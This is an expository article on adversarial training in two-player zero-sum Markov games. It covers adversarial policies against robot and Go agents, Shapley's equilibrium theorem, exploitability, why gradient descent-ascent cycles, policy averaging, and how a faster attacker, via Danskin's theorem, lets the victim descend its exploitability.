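# Two-timescale adversarial training in Markov games: cycling, convergence to Nash equilibrium and the robustness of the trained policy

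## The game between a victim and an attacker

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns a policy by trial and error. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in every situation. Adversarial training is one way to make a policy robust. A developer trains the policy (the victim) alongside a second policy (the attacker), which is trained only to make the victim do badly. In two-timescale adversarial training, the attacker learns much faster than the victim. This difference in speed affects whether the two policies settle and how well the trained victim performs against attackers it did not face in training.

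The usual alternative is self-play, where a policy practises against copies or older versions of itself. Self-play produces strong policies that still have weaknesses. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues demonstrated this in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) with simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. They froze these victims and trained a new opponent against each one for just 20 million steps. In one task, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The self-play blocker won 47% of episodes. The new blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted poses, and the runner fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of episodes against the same attacker, although this change made it worse against the self-play blocker.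 The attacker had therefore found observations that the runner's policy handled badly, rather than learning to block.

Training the runner further against the attacker that beat it cut that attacker's win rate to about 10%. But the retrained runner lost skill against the normal blocker, and a new attacker trained against it won at least as often as the first one had. The new attacker used a different method, lying down and tripping the runner. Mixing normal and adversarial opponents during retraining preserved more of the runner's skill against the normal blocker but did not protect it against new attackers.

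Expert-level Go programs have the same problem as the robots, which were not very skilled at their sport. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker that won over 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest public Go program, at superhuman settings. The attacker loses to amateurs. KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to the program's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the defended program never lost to the old attacker, but that training the attacker further, with 8% of the compute used for the defence, raised its win rate to 92%. They also tried nine rounds of alternating attack and defence. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the victim's training compute, still won 81% of games against the final victim at a moderate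 search setting. Results in fighting games are similar. In the Street Fighter experiments of *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods that train against a population of opponents mostly produced policies that were harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode, but newly trained exploiters still beat them.

In all these cases, the victim's record against its training partners poorly predicted its record against an opponent trained specifically to beat it. Describing the situation as a game helps specify what a better training method should achieve.

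### Zero-sum Markov games

The standard model is the two-player zero-sum Markov game, also called a stochastic game. Shapley introduced it in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and Solan and Vieille call it the first general dynamic model of a game in *Stochastic games* (2015). The game has finitely many states, and each player has finitely many actions. In each round, both players see the current state s, then the victim chooses an action a and the attacker an action b simultaneously. The victim pays the attacker an amount r(s, a, b) between −1 and 1, where a negative amount means that the attacker pays the victim. The game then moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, b) or stops. It stops with probability at least ζ > 0 in every round, so it lasts at most 1/ζ rounds on average.

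Many papers replace the stopping probability with a discount factor γ and weight the payment in round t by γᵗ. The two versions are interchangeable because, as *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018) notes, one can read the discount rate 1 − γ as the chance that the game ends after each round.

Write x for the victim's policy and y for the attacker's. Both are stationary, meaning that they depend on the current state and not on the history, and both may randomise. The loss f(x, y) is the expected total payment from victim to attacker when the first state comes from a fixed starting distribution. The victim minimises f and the attacker maximises it. Nothing here requires the two agents to have started out as rivals. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, point out that if someone takes over one agent in a cooperative system in order to hurt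 another, the contest between those two is zero-sum whatever the agents' original goals were. (They also limit how often the attacker has control, through an attack budget. For now the attacker has control all the time.)

A best response is a policy that does as well as possible against a fixed opponent. Finding one is much easier than solving the game, because the attacker can treat a fixed victim as part of the environment, and the two-player game becomes an ordinary single-player reinforcement learning problem. Standard algorithms are therefore enough to attack a frozen policy, and Gleave and colleagues used one of them, proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

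A pair (x\*, y\*) is a Nash equilibrium if each policy is a best response to the other. In symbols, for every x and every y,

f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ f(x, y\*).

Self-play had not reached an equilibrium in the robot experiment. The runner's self-play blocker won 47% of the time, but another blocker won 86% against the same runner. If the runner and its self-play blocker had been in equilibrium, the left-hand inequality would have ruled out any blocker that won more than 47%.

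Shapley proved that every such game has an equilibrium in stationary policies, and that

min over x of max over y of f(x, y) = max over y of min over x of f(x, y).

The common number is the value of the game, v\*. The proof is short enough to sketch, following the modern presentation of Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*. Suppose we have a guess v(s′) of what it is worth to continue from each state s′. Then in state s the players face a one-round game, a table with one entry per pair of actions:

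r(s, a, b) + Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′), with the sum over all s′.

Von Neumann had shown in 1928 that a table game like this has a value if the players may randomise. Each pass computes that value for every state and uses the results as the new guess. If two guesses differ by at most c, the table entries differ by at most (1 − ζ)c, because the game continues with probability at most 1 − ζ, and the values of the tables differ by no more than the entries do. Each pass therefore multiplies the error by at most 1 − ζ. If ζ = 0.1, 44 passes reduce any initial error to less than a hundredth of its size. The guesses converge to the same fixed point from any starting guess, and if both players use optimal mixed strategies for the resulting tables, they are in equilibrium.

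The equality of min-max and max-min is a classical fact for functions that are convex in x and concave in y, but the loss of a Markov game is neither. For example, suppose the victim reaches a second state only if it takes a certain action in the first, which it takes with probability p, and incurs a loss of 1 there only if it takes a certain action in the second, which it takes with probability q. Its expected loss is then pq, which is neither convex nor concave in (p, q). For arbitrary functions of this kind, min-max can be strictly larger than max-min, and an equilibrium may not exist. The equality still holds for Markov games because of their round-by-round structure, which the proof uses at every step.

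A developer who deploys a frozen policy moves first, and an attacker who trains against it moves second and can practise against it without limit. The equality implies that moving second gives the attacker no advantage in a zero-sum Markov game, as long as the developer deploys an equilibrium policy and the attacker cannot predict the policy's random choices.

Shapley's argument also gives an algorithm, but it is impractical for large games because it needs the complete table of payments and transition probabilities and solves a table game in every state on every pass. Go has around 10 to the power 172 states, and the robots move in continuous spaces, where Shapley's finite setting does not apply as it stands. Even in small games, the value is in general an irrational number when all the inputs are fractions, as *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (2019)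 observes. Convergence results therefore aim for policies within some small error of equilibrium.

### Exploitability

For a victim who moves first, one number matters most: its loss against the worst attacker,

Φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y).

This is the victim's exploitability, and a lower value means a more robust victim. Some papers, including Wang and colleagues', subtract the value v\* so that a perfect policy scores zero, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. The measure is one-sided because it does not account for how well the attacker would defend itself.

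An equilibrium victim policy has the lowest exploitability of all. Let (x\*, y\*) be an equilibrium and x any other victim policy. Then

Φ(x\*) = f(x\*, y\*) ≤ f(x, y\*) ≤ Φ(x).

The first step holds because y\* is a best response to x\*, the second because x\* is a best response to y\*, and the third because Φ(x) is a maximum over all attackers and y\* is one of them. Liu and colleagues prove the same proposition using the min-max equality, but this direct proof needs only the definition of equilibrium.

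If training produces a victim x with the lowest possible Φ, the attacker at the end of training need not be an equilibrium policy. By Shapley's theorem some equilibrium attacker y\* exists, and x paired with y\* is an equilibrium, so in that sense x is an equilibrium policy. But training need not ever find y\*. The final attacker may be a specialist with glaring weaknesses of its own, like the blocker that cannot stand up. That is fine for a developer who intends to ship the victim and discard the attacker, and Liu and colleagues remark that a full equilibrium gives more than robust training needs.

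In large games nobody can compute the maximum in Φ(x) exactly, so researchers train an attacker y and report f(x, y), which is at most Φ(x). A successful attack therefore proves that the victim is weak, but an attack may fail only because the attacker's training got stuck. Published exploitability figures for games like Go and Street Fighter are lower bounds, and how informative they are depends on how hard researchers tried to find an attack. Even the lowest achievable Φ may be high. Gleave and colleagues restricted themselves to zero-sum games partly because even the optimal policy may be exploitable in a collaborative activity such as driving, where no style of driving is safe against every possible driver in the other lane.

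### Policy gradients and gradient descent-ascent

The training methods in this area mostly adjust policies by policy gradient: they estimate how the loss would change if the policy's parameters changed slightly, and take a small step in the helpful direction. The simplest choice of parameters is direct parameterisation, where the parameters are the action probabilities themselves. The victim's x is then a table with one entry x(s, a) for each state and action, and the entries for each state are non-negative and sum to one. (Neural networks usually output arbitrary scores and convert them to probabilities with a softmax function. Much of the theory starts with the direct version because it is easier to analyse.)

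With direct parameterisation the gradient has a readable form, which Cen and Chi (2023), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, give for the discounted case. In the notation used here,

∂f/∂x(s, a) = n(s) · Q(s, a).

Here n(s) is the expected number of visits to state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected loss from then on if the victim takes action a in s and both players afterwards follow their current policies. Because n(s) is a factor in the gradient, the gradient is close to zero in states the players rarely reach under their current policies, however badly the victim would play there. This is at least one way a weakness in the victim's policy can survive long training, and an attacker can exploit it by steering the game into those states.

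A player can estimate this gradient without knowing the rules of the game. With the REINFORCE estimator, it runs one episode, adds up its rewards, and multiplies the total by the summed gradients of the log-probabilities of its own actions. The estimate is noisy but correct on average. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, stress that each player can do this using only the states and its own actions and rewards, without seeing the opponent's actions.

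When both players take such steps, the procedure is gradient descent-ascent (GDA). The victim steps down its gradient and the attacker steps up its own:

x ← Proj[ x − η_x · ∂f/∂x ]

y ← Proj[ y + η_y · ∂f/∂y ]

Proj moves the result to the nearest valid table of probabilities, since a raw step could make an entry negative or leave probabilities that no longer sum to 1. The step sizes η_x and η_y set how fast the victim and the attacker learn, and their ratio, ρ = η_y / η_x, is the timescale ratio. At ρ = 1 the two learn at the same speed, and at ρ = 100 the attacker's steps are a hundred times as large as the victim's for a gradient of the same size.

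GDA improves the victim against the attacker it currently faces, without ever computing Φ. This assumes that the current attacker approximates the worst one reasonably well, and how well it does so depends on how fast the attacker learns.

### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is a very small game that shows most of what can go wrong. Each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails. The victim pays the attacker 1 if the coins match, and the attacker pays the victim 1 if they differ. This is a Markov game with one state and one round.

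Let the victim show heads with probability p and the attacker with probability q. The victim's expected loss is the probability of a match minus the probability of a mismatch, which works out to (2p − 1)(2q − 1). Put x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1, so that −1 means always tails, 0 a fair coin and 1 always heads. Then

f(x, y) = xy, with x and y in [−1, 1].

The best attacker plays y = 1 when the victim's x is positive and y = −1 when it is negative, and in both cases the victim loses Φ(x) = |x|. The only equilibrium is (0, 0), where both players choose each side with equal probability and the value is 0. This equilibrium exists only because the players can randomise. If they had to choose a fixed side, whoever committed first would lose every time, so min-max would be 1 and max-min would be −1.

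The game also shows that a victim can be as robust as possible even when the attacker is not playing an equilibrium strategy. At x = 0 the victim loses nothing on average against any attacker, so its exploitability is zero, the best possible value, and y = 1 is as good a response as any other. But the pair (0, 1) is not an equilibrium, because the victim could switch to tails and win every round.

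Retraining against a single attacker fails here as it did with the robots. A victim that shows heads 70% of the time has x = 0.4 and Φ(x) = 0.4, and the attacker that exploits it always shows heads. If the victim retrains against that attacker until it plays a best response, it will always show tails. It then wins every round against the old attacker but loses every round to a new one that shows tails, so retraining has raised its exploitability from 0.4 to 1. Liu and colleagues describe this kind of failure as overfitting to one attacker.

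GDA takes small steps instead of jumping to a best response, and lets the attacker adapt along the way. For matching pennies ∂f/∂x = y and ∂f/∂y = x, so away from the edges of the square the updates are

x ← x − η_x · y

y ← y + η_y · x.

Each player's step depends only on the other's position. The victim at x = 0.4 moves towards the fair coin if the attacker leans towards heads, and away from it if the attacker leans towards tails. With equal step sizes, the pair cycles around (0, 0) without approaching it.

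## Why training both sides at the same speed cycles

Suppose first that both players adjust continuously instead of in steps. The matching pennies updates become dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x, and the squared distance from the equilibrium never changes:

d(x² + y²)/dt = 2x · (−y) + 2y · x = 0.

So the pair moves in a circle. For example, a victim might start at x = 0.4, showing heads 70% of the time, against an attacker that starts with a fair coin. The attacker begins to favour heads, so the victim moves back towards a fair coin and reaches x = 0 a quarter of a lap later. By then the attacker shows heads 70% of the time, and tails does well against that, so the victim carries on towards tails. It passes through x = 0, the best possible policy, twice per lap without stopping. Its exploitability |x| swings between 0 and 0.4 for as long as training lasts, so the final victim's robustness depends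 on when the developer stops.

### Simultaneous and alternating steps

Real training moves in steps of finite size. In simultaneous GDA, both players compute their gradients at the old position and then move together. With a common step size η, the new squared distance is

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²),

so each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1 the distance grows about 1.64-fold in 100 steps, or 37% per lap. The victim that started at 0.4 reaches the edge of the square after 188 steps, near the end of its third lap, and at that point it shows heads every time. The projection then keeps the pair inside the square, where it settles into a loop that touches all four sides. The victim's exploitability now swings between 0 and 1, so training has made the worst moments worse than the starting point.

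Smaller steps only delay this: with η = 0.01, the pair takes about a hundred times as many steps to reach the edge. Shrinking the step size during training does not help either, because every step, however small, multiplies the distance by more than one. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, explain the drift geometrically. Continuous play follows the circle, while a finite step follows the tangent, which always ends outside the circle.

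Their own subject is what happens when the players take turns. The victim steps first, and the attacker then computes its gradient at the victim's new position. Developers who train neural networks often do this anyway, since it saves them from keeping a copy of the old parameters. Write x′ and y′ for the new positions, so that x′ = x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx′. Then

x′² − x² = −ηy(x′ + x) and y′² − y² = ηx′(y′ + y).

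Adding the two lines gives η(x′y′ − xy), so x² + y² − ηxy has the same value before and after the step. The orbit therefore lies on an ellipse that is close to a circle. For the victim that starts at 0.4 with η = 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium always stays between 0.39 and 0.41. Bailey and colleagues prove the same for every game of the form xᵀAy with no bounds on x and y, as long as the steps are not too large (in matching pennies, η below 2). Taking turns stops the outward drift but does not bring the pair closer to the equilibrium.

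### Where the rotation comes from

None of this is special to coins. Take any smooth loss f, give each player one parameter, and put the equilibrium at (0, 0). Close to it, continuous GDA follows

dx/dt = −f_xx · x − f_xy · y

dy/dt = f_xy · x + f_yy · y.

Here f_xx and f_yy are the second derivatives of f with respect to each player's own parameter. The cross-derivative f_xy measures how much one player's gradient changes when the other player moves. It has a minus sign in the victim's line and a plus sign in the attacker's, because the victim descends the same function that the attacker climbs. If f_xy is positive, a higher x pushes y up, and the higher y pushes x down. The lower x then pushes y down, which pushes x back up, so the two parameters cycle.

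Ordinary training, where one learner minimises a single loss L over all its parameters, cannot do this. The cross-derivative then has the same sign in both lines, which makes the matrix of coefficients symmetric. Symmetric matrices have only real eigenvalues, and rotation needs complex ones. There is also a more basic reason. Under continuous descent dL/dt = −(∂L/∂x)² − (∂L/∂y)², so the loss falls until the gradient is zero, and a path that always goes downhill can't return to where it started. Under GDA the victim's movement lowers f while the attacker's raises it:

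df/dt = −(∂f/∂x)² + (∂f/∂y)².

In matching pennies this equals x² − y², which changes sign four times per lap. A developer who watches the loss during adversarial training sees it rise and fall but learns little about whether the victim is improving.

The own-parameter terms can damp the rotation. If f = xy + (c/2)(x² − y²) with c > 0, each player is penalised for moving away from the centre, and continuous play spirals inwards. Simultaneous steps also converge if η is below 2c/(1 + c²). The regularisation methods covered in a later section add damping on purpose. Matching pennies has no damping because each player's expected payoff is linear in its own probabilities, so f_xx and f_yy are both zero. The same is true of every matrix game, which has one state and one round.

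In a Markov game the loss is not linear in a player's own policy, but this nonlinearity provides no damping at an equilibrium where both players give every action positive probability in every state. When the attacker plays its equilibrium policy y\*, a victim policy that uses all its actions can be a best response only if all of them are equally good in every state the game reaches. Every victim policy then does equally well against y\*, so f(x, y\*) is constant in x and its second derivative is zero. The same argument applies to the attacker, so only the cross-derivative remains near such an equilibrium. Unless that is also zero, simultaneous steps at equal speed spiral outwards, as they do in matching pennies.

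### Jumping to the best response

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues showed that players in rock-paper-scissors can fail to settle even when both respond fully instead of taking small steps. The game's only equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time. They compared five training methods by the exploitability of the victim's current policy. Two were simultaneous and alternating GDA. In another two, both players jumped straight to a best response, either simultaneously or in turns. None of these four reached low exploitability. In the fifth, the attacker jumped to a best response while the victim took a single gradient step, and exploitability came close to zero.

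The jumps fail because the players go in a circle. If the victim plays rock, the attacker switches to paper, the victim to scissors, the attacker to rock, the victim to paper, the attacker to scissors, and the victim is back at rock. At every point the victim plays a single action, which the right attacker beats every time, so the victim's exploitability stays at 1, the worst possible value. Each round repeats the failure seen when the victim is retrained against one attacker. In this comparison, the victim became robust when only the attacker responded strongly, but not when both players did. The next section explains why that asymmetry helps. The comparison covers only one tiny game, so it can't show how often the same thing happens in larger ones.

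Players who make these jumps can also cycle in games with many states. Daskalakis and colleagues cite Anne Condon's 1990 proof of this for simple stochastic games, where only one player chooses an action in each state and payments occur only at the end. In policy iteration, a standard single-player method, the learner calculates the long-run value of each action under the current policies, then switches to the best action in every state. This reaches a best response against a fixed opponent. But when both players do it independently, they can cycle and never approach an equilibrium, even if each has exact values for its actions. They can also cycle if both compute a full best response at each round. The procedure converges if one player uses policy iteration and the other computes a best response at each round.

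In matching pennies, the equilibrium is in mixed strategies, so a learner has to settle on exact probabilities. Learners can also cycle in Condon's games, where nobody needs to randomise. Only one player acts in each state, so the tables in Shapley's proof have a single row or a single column, and the best choice in each is one definite action. Each player therefore has a fixed plan to find, but two competent learners can still miss it because each optimises against a policy that the other is about to abandon.

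### Players that remember

GDA and best response both react to the opponent's latest policy. A player using a follow-the-regularised-leader method instead responds to the whole history of play. The player keeps a score for each action, equal to the total payoff the action would have earned so far, and chooses the mix of actions that maximises the average score minus a penalty. The penalty usually discourages putting all the probability on one action. With an entropy penalty, this becomes the multiplicative weights method, where an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. A quadratic penalty gives a method related to gradient ascent.

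These methods have an excellent guarantee on regret, the usual standard. Regret is the difference between what a player earned and what the best fixed policy would have earned against the same sequence of opponents. In continuous time, average regret falls in proportion to 1/t whatever the opponent does, but the players still do not settle. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies two such learners in a zero-sum matrix game with an interior equilibrium, one where both players use all their actions. It proves that from almost every starting point the players return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often, even if they use different penalties.

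The proof generalises what happened in matching pennies. An action's payoff depends only on the opponent's mix, so a player's own scores have no direct effect on how fast they grow. As a result, a set of possible starting scores can stretch and bend as it moves, but its volume stays the same, so it can't shrink to a point. A conserved quantity, analogous to x² + y², also keeps the differences between scores bounded. Poincaré showed in 1890 that a bounded flow which preserves volume must keep returning close to where it started. Tracking area also explains the difference between the two kinds of GDA step. When the players take turns, each move shears the plane parallel to one axis and preserves area, whereas a simultaneous step multiplies area by 1 + η².

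If the game has no interior equilibrium, the players gradually stop using the actions that no equilibrium uses and then cycle among the rest. Mertikopoulos and colleagues conclude that these learners can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and neither player randomises in it. Many games that matter for robustness don't meet this condition, because a predictable victim is often easy to exploit.

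Finite steps again make matters worse. Bailey and colleagues recount that Bailey and Piliouras proved in 2018 that the step-by-step versions of these methods, including multiplicative weights, move away from the equilibrium in zero-sum games. This holds whether the steps are large, small, shrinking or different for the two players, and even if the players use different methods from the family. Cheung and Piliouras showed a year later that the motion is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. Two training runs that differ only by a rounding error may therefore end with quite different victims.

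In fictitious play, each player gives a best response to the average of the opponent's past actions. Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play need not reach an equilibrium. His example is a three-action game that resembles rock-paper-scissors but is not zero-sum. Play that starts near the game's only equilibrium spirals away from it into a cycle through six pairs of actions. The time spent at each pair grows geometrically from one lap to the next, so even the players' long-run averages keep moving.

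Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, give a test for which cycles of this kind attract nearby play. Under best-response learning, the players' scores change at a constant rate until a different action has the highest score, and then the rates change. One lap of a given cycle therefore multiplies the list of scores by a fixed matrix, whose eigenvalues and eigenvectors determine whether nearby play converges to the cycle. The test runs in polynomial time for a proposed cycle with any number of players. The answer is the same for the replicator dynamic, the continuous version of multiplicative weights.

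Matching pennies is a borderline case of this test. Its cycle has four steps: the victim switches to tails, the attacker follows, the victim switches to heads, and the attacker follows again. One lap returns the scores exactly to their starting values, so there are infinitely many nested orbits, and the starting point decides which one the players follow. A small push moves them to a neighbouring orbit, where they stay, whereas Shapley's cycle pulls nearby play towards itself. Small changes to an algorithm probably matter so much in zero-sum games because nothing pulls the players back to their old orbit or carries them further away. Moving simultaneously instead of in turns is enough to send them outwards, and the slight inward correction from optimistic and extragradient methods is enough to make them converge.

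### Averaging the policies

An old fix for cycling in matrix games is to train as before but use the average of all the policies instead of the last one. In matching pennies the orbit circles the equilibrium, so its average lies near the centre. With alternating steps, each attacker update adds η times the victim's new position to the attacker's, so over T steps the victim's positions sum to (y_T − y_0)/η, where y_0 and y_T are the attacker's first and last positions. For the orbit that starts at (0.4, 0), with η = 0.1, the victim's average is at most about 4/T in size. After 1,000 steps the averaged victim has an exploitability of at most 0.004, although the current victim still reaches 0.4 on every lap.

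The general argument needs only low regret. Let x̄ and ȳ be the average policies over T steps, f̄ the average loss, and R_x and R_y the players' average regrets. Then

Φ(x̄) = max over y of f(x̄, y) ≤ max over y of (1/T) Σ f(x_t, y) = f̄ + R_y

v\* ≥ min over x of f(x, ȳ) ≥ min over x of (1/T) Σ f(x, y_t) = f̄ − R_x.

Subtracting gives Φ(x̄) − v\* ≤ R_x + R_y. If both regrets go to zero, the averaged victim becomes as robust as any victim can be, even if the policies never stop cycling. Simultaneous GDA drives both regrets to zero when the developer shrinks its step size at the right rate or tunes it to the length of the run. The error then falls in proportion to 1/√T.

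Alternating steps do better, but this was not proved until 2025 for games in which the players' policies are probabilities. The proof is difficult because the projection interferes with the conserved quantity at the boundary. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) shows that in a matrix game with an interior equilibrium, the duality gap of the averaged policies falls in proportion to 1/T after T steps if the step size is small and constant. This gap is the total amount the two players could gain if each switched to a best response against the other's average policy. For rock-paper-scissors with the largest step size the theorem allows, about 0.19, the bound is roughly 54/T, which guarantees a gap below 0.01 after about 5,400 steps.

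The current policies do not converge in this result. In the paper's rock-paper-scissors run, the players first hit the edge of the set of valid probabilities several times. Each collision lowers the conserved quantity, until the orbit no longer touches the edge. From then on the players circle indefinitely, and the gap of the average begins to shrink at the 1/T rate. Liu and colleagues found that alternating GDA stays exploitable, but they measured the current victim, so their finding does not conflict with the theorem of Nan and colleagues.

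For games without an interior equilibrium, the theorem covers only runs that start close enough to an equilibrium. In experiments on random matrix games with up to 60 actions for one player and 120 for the other, however, averaged alternating GDA followed the 1/T rate from random starting points over a million steps. Simultaneous GDA with the same constant step size did not converge, even after averaging.

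The argument for averaging fails in Markov games. The first inequality above assumes that the average policy's loss is at most the average of the individual policies' losses, which is true when f is convex in x. (The second needs f to be concave in y.) This assumption does not hold in the earlier two-state example, where the expected loss is pq. Suppose one policy always enters the second state but never takes the harmful action, and another never enters but would take the harmful action if it did. Both have zero loss. Their average enters half the time and, once there, takes the harmful action half the time, so its expected loss is 1/4.

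A developer can avoid this by storing the policies and drawing one at random at the start of each episode. The expected loss against any fixed attacker policy is then the average of the stored policies' losses, even if the loss is not convex. But an attacker that remembers earlier rounds may work out during a long episode which policy it faces. A more serious problem is that the regrets may not be low, because the standard proof that gradient steps have low regret also uses convexity. Daskalakis and colleagues point out more generally that averaging depends critically on a property that policy gradient training in Markov games lacks.

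Averaging is harder with neural networks, because averaging their weights is not the same as averaging their behaviour. For example, a network with one hidden unit that turns an input s into the output v · tanh(w · s) behaves the same with weights w = 1, v = 1 as with w = −1, v = −1, because the two minus signs cancel. The average of these two sets of weights is w = 0, v = 0, which gives an output of zero for every input. Large networks have many such equivalent settings. Averaging weights from nearby points in one run often works well in practice, but the policies in a cycle can be far apart, and the theory above does not cover averages of weights. The developer can average the output probabilities instead, but this means storing and running many networks, or training another network to imitate the mixture. Averaging probabilities also brings back the problem with averaged action probabilities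 in the two-state example.

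## How a faster attacker changes the dynamics

In the rock-paper-scissors comparison, exploitability came close to zero only when the attacker jumped to a best response and the victim took a small step. That is an extreme case of timescale separation, in which the attacker learns much faster than the victim. Because the victim barely changes while the attacker adapts to it, the victim trains against an attacker that is already close to its best response.

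Developers can make the attacker faster in three ways. They can use an oracle to compute the attacker's exact best response before every victim step. They can let the attacker take many gradient steps, k, for each victim step. Or they can let both players take one step at a time but make the attacker's step size larger than the victim's by a large factor ρ.

The oracle is the easiest form to analyse but usually takes too much computation. In Kuhn poker, a version of poker with three cards, Liu and colleagues could compute best responses by searching the whole game tree. For a simulated robot, a best response takes an entire training run. The attack on the runner took 20 million time steps, so 1,000 victim steps would take 20 billion if every attacker started from scratch. The other two forms start from the previous attacker, which takes much less computation because a victim that has barely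 changed usually has nearly the same worst-case attacker as before. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the version with unequal step sizes as a nested loop in which the outer loop updates before the inner one finishes.

### Why the victim descends its exploitability

Suppose the attacker always plays a best response y\*(x). The victim's loss is then Φ(x), its exploitability, and the victim should step down the gradient of Φ. That gradient looks hard to compute because the best response changes when x does. With one parameter per player, the chain rule gives

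dΦ/dx = ∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂y · dy\*/dx.

But the last term is zero. If y\* is inside the allowed range, ∂f/∂y is zero there because y\* maximises f. If y\* is at the edge of the range and f is still rising towards that edge, a small change in x leaves y\* where it is, so dy\*/dx is zero. The victim can therefore use its ordinary gradient, treating the attacker as fixed.

Danskin proved a rigorous version in 1967. It requires a closed and bounded set of attacker policies and a gradient ∂f/∂x that varies continuously. If the best response at x is unique, Φ is differentiable there and

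∇Φ(x) = ∇ₓf(x, y\*(x)).

In matching pennies, the unique worst attacker for a victim at x = 0.4 is y = 1. The victim's gradient against this attacker is 1, which is also the slope of Φ(x) = |x| there. At equal speeds, the attacker may still be playing tails more often than heads when the victim is at 0.4, which gives the victim's gradient the wrong sign.

An attacker that has not reached its best response can also mislead the victim. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example where the attacker maximises max(y, 0)² over y between −1 and 1. The best choice is y = 1, but the function is flat for negative y, so a gradient-based attacker that starts there never moves, and making it faster does not help. The victim's gradient against this attacker is also zero, so training stops while the victim is still weak.

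### When several attacks are equally good

If there are several best responses, Φ may have a kink, and Danskin's theorem gives only its rate of change in each direction. For a small move in direction d, this rate is

max over best responses y of d · ∇ₓf(x, y).

A direction therefore lowers Φ only if it lowers the loss against every best response. A gradient step against one best response may not lower the loss against the others.

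For example, suppose the victim in rock-paper-scissors plays rock with probability 5/12, paper with 3/12 and scissors with 4/12. It loses an average of 1/12 per round to an attacker that always plays rock, and the same to one that always plays paper. If the oracle returns the rock attacker, the victim's gradient step moves probability from scissors to paper. Moving one percentage point lowers its loss to rock from 0.083 to 0.063 but raises its loss to paper from 0.083 to 0.093. This makes the victim more exploitable, and a smaller step would too, though by less. Moving probability from rock to paper would have lowered both losses.

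*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), a well-known paper on image classifiers, made an error on this point. In its setting, the attacker alters an image slightly to make the classifier misread it. The paper stated, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that the gradient at any worst-case attack, if it isn't zero, gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi, 2023) gave a counterexample and proposed computing the victim's direction from several attacks at once. The corollary would be true if both players wanted a lower loss, because lowering any one of several tied lowest losses lowers the minimum. But the attacker wants a higher loss, and when several attacks tie for the highest, a step that lowers the loss for only one of them leaves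 the maximum unchanged, or raises it if the loss for another goes up.

Ties are common in these games. At an equilibrium where the attacker mixes several actions, all of them are best responses to the victim's equilibrium policy, so training moves toward a tie. Ties do limited harm when f is convex in x, as it is in a matrix game, because the gradient against any best response is then a subgradient of Φ. This is the version of Danskin's theorem that *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses. A small enough subgradient step brings the victim closer to the set of optimal policies even when Φ briefly rises. In the example, the attacker now prefers paper, so the victim's next step moves a percentage point from rock to scissors. Its losses to rock and paper are then both 0.073, lower than at the start. In a Markov game Φ is not convex, and the convergence proof in a later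 section works with a smoothed version of it.

### From stochastic approximation to games

The general theory of fast and slow learners comes from stochastic approximation, the study of algorithms that take small steps based on noisy measurements. In 1997 Borkar analysed two such algorithms that run together and affect each other. Leslie and Collins (2003), in *Convergent multiple-timescales reinforcement learning algorithms in normal form games*, brought his result to games. In the notation used here, with step sizes that change as training goes on, the conditions are

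Σ η_x = ∞, Σ η_x² < ∞, Σ η_y = ∞, Σ η_y² < ∞, and η_x/η_y → 0.

The infinite sums let each player move as far as it needs to, and the finite sums of squares let the noise average out. The last condition makes the timescale ratio ρ grow without limit. For example, if the victim's step size at step n is 1/n and the attacker's is n to the power −0.6, ρ is about 16 after a thousand steps and 250 after a million.

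Borkar's theorem also requires that, for every fixed victim, the attacker converges to a single resting point from any start, and that this point moves smoothly as the victim changes. Under these conditions, the gap between the attacker and its resting point shrinks to zero, and the victim learns as if the attacker were always at that point. If the resting point is the unique best response, Danskin's theorem implies that the victim is descending Φ.

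The original result assumed that the parameters stay bounded, which is always true of tables of probabilities but may not be true of a neural network's weights. It also assumed that the noise at each step is independent of earlier noise, which is rarely true in reinforcement learning, where each state depends on the one before. Mahadevan and colleagues proved boundedness and convergence without either assumption. They applied their result to an algorithm that estimates the value of a single player's policy, not to a game.

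Running two learners at different speeds can also stabilize a pair that would be unstable at equal speeds. Vidyasagar (2026), in *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, explains that a linear system is stable at a large enough difference in speed if the fast learner is stable with the slow one frozen, and the slow learner is stable with the fast one at its resting point. For nonlinear systems that meet similar conditions, Vidyasagar proves that the mean squared error after n steps falls almost as fast as 1/n. The best earlier bound without averaging was n^(−2/3).

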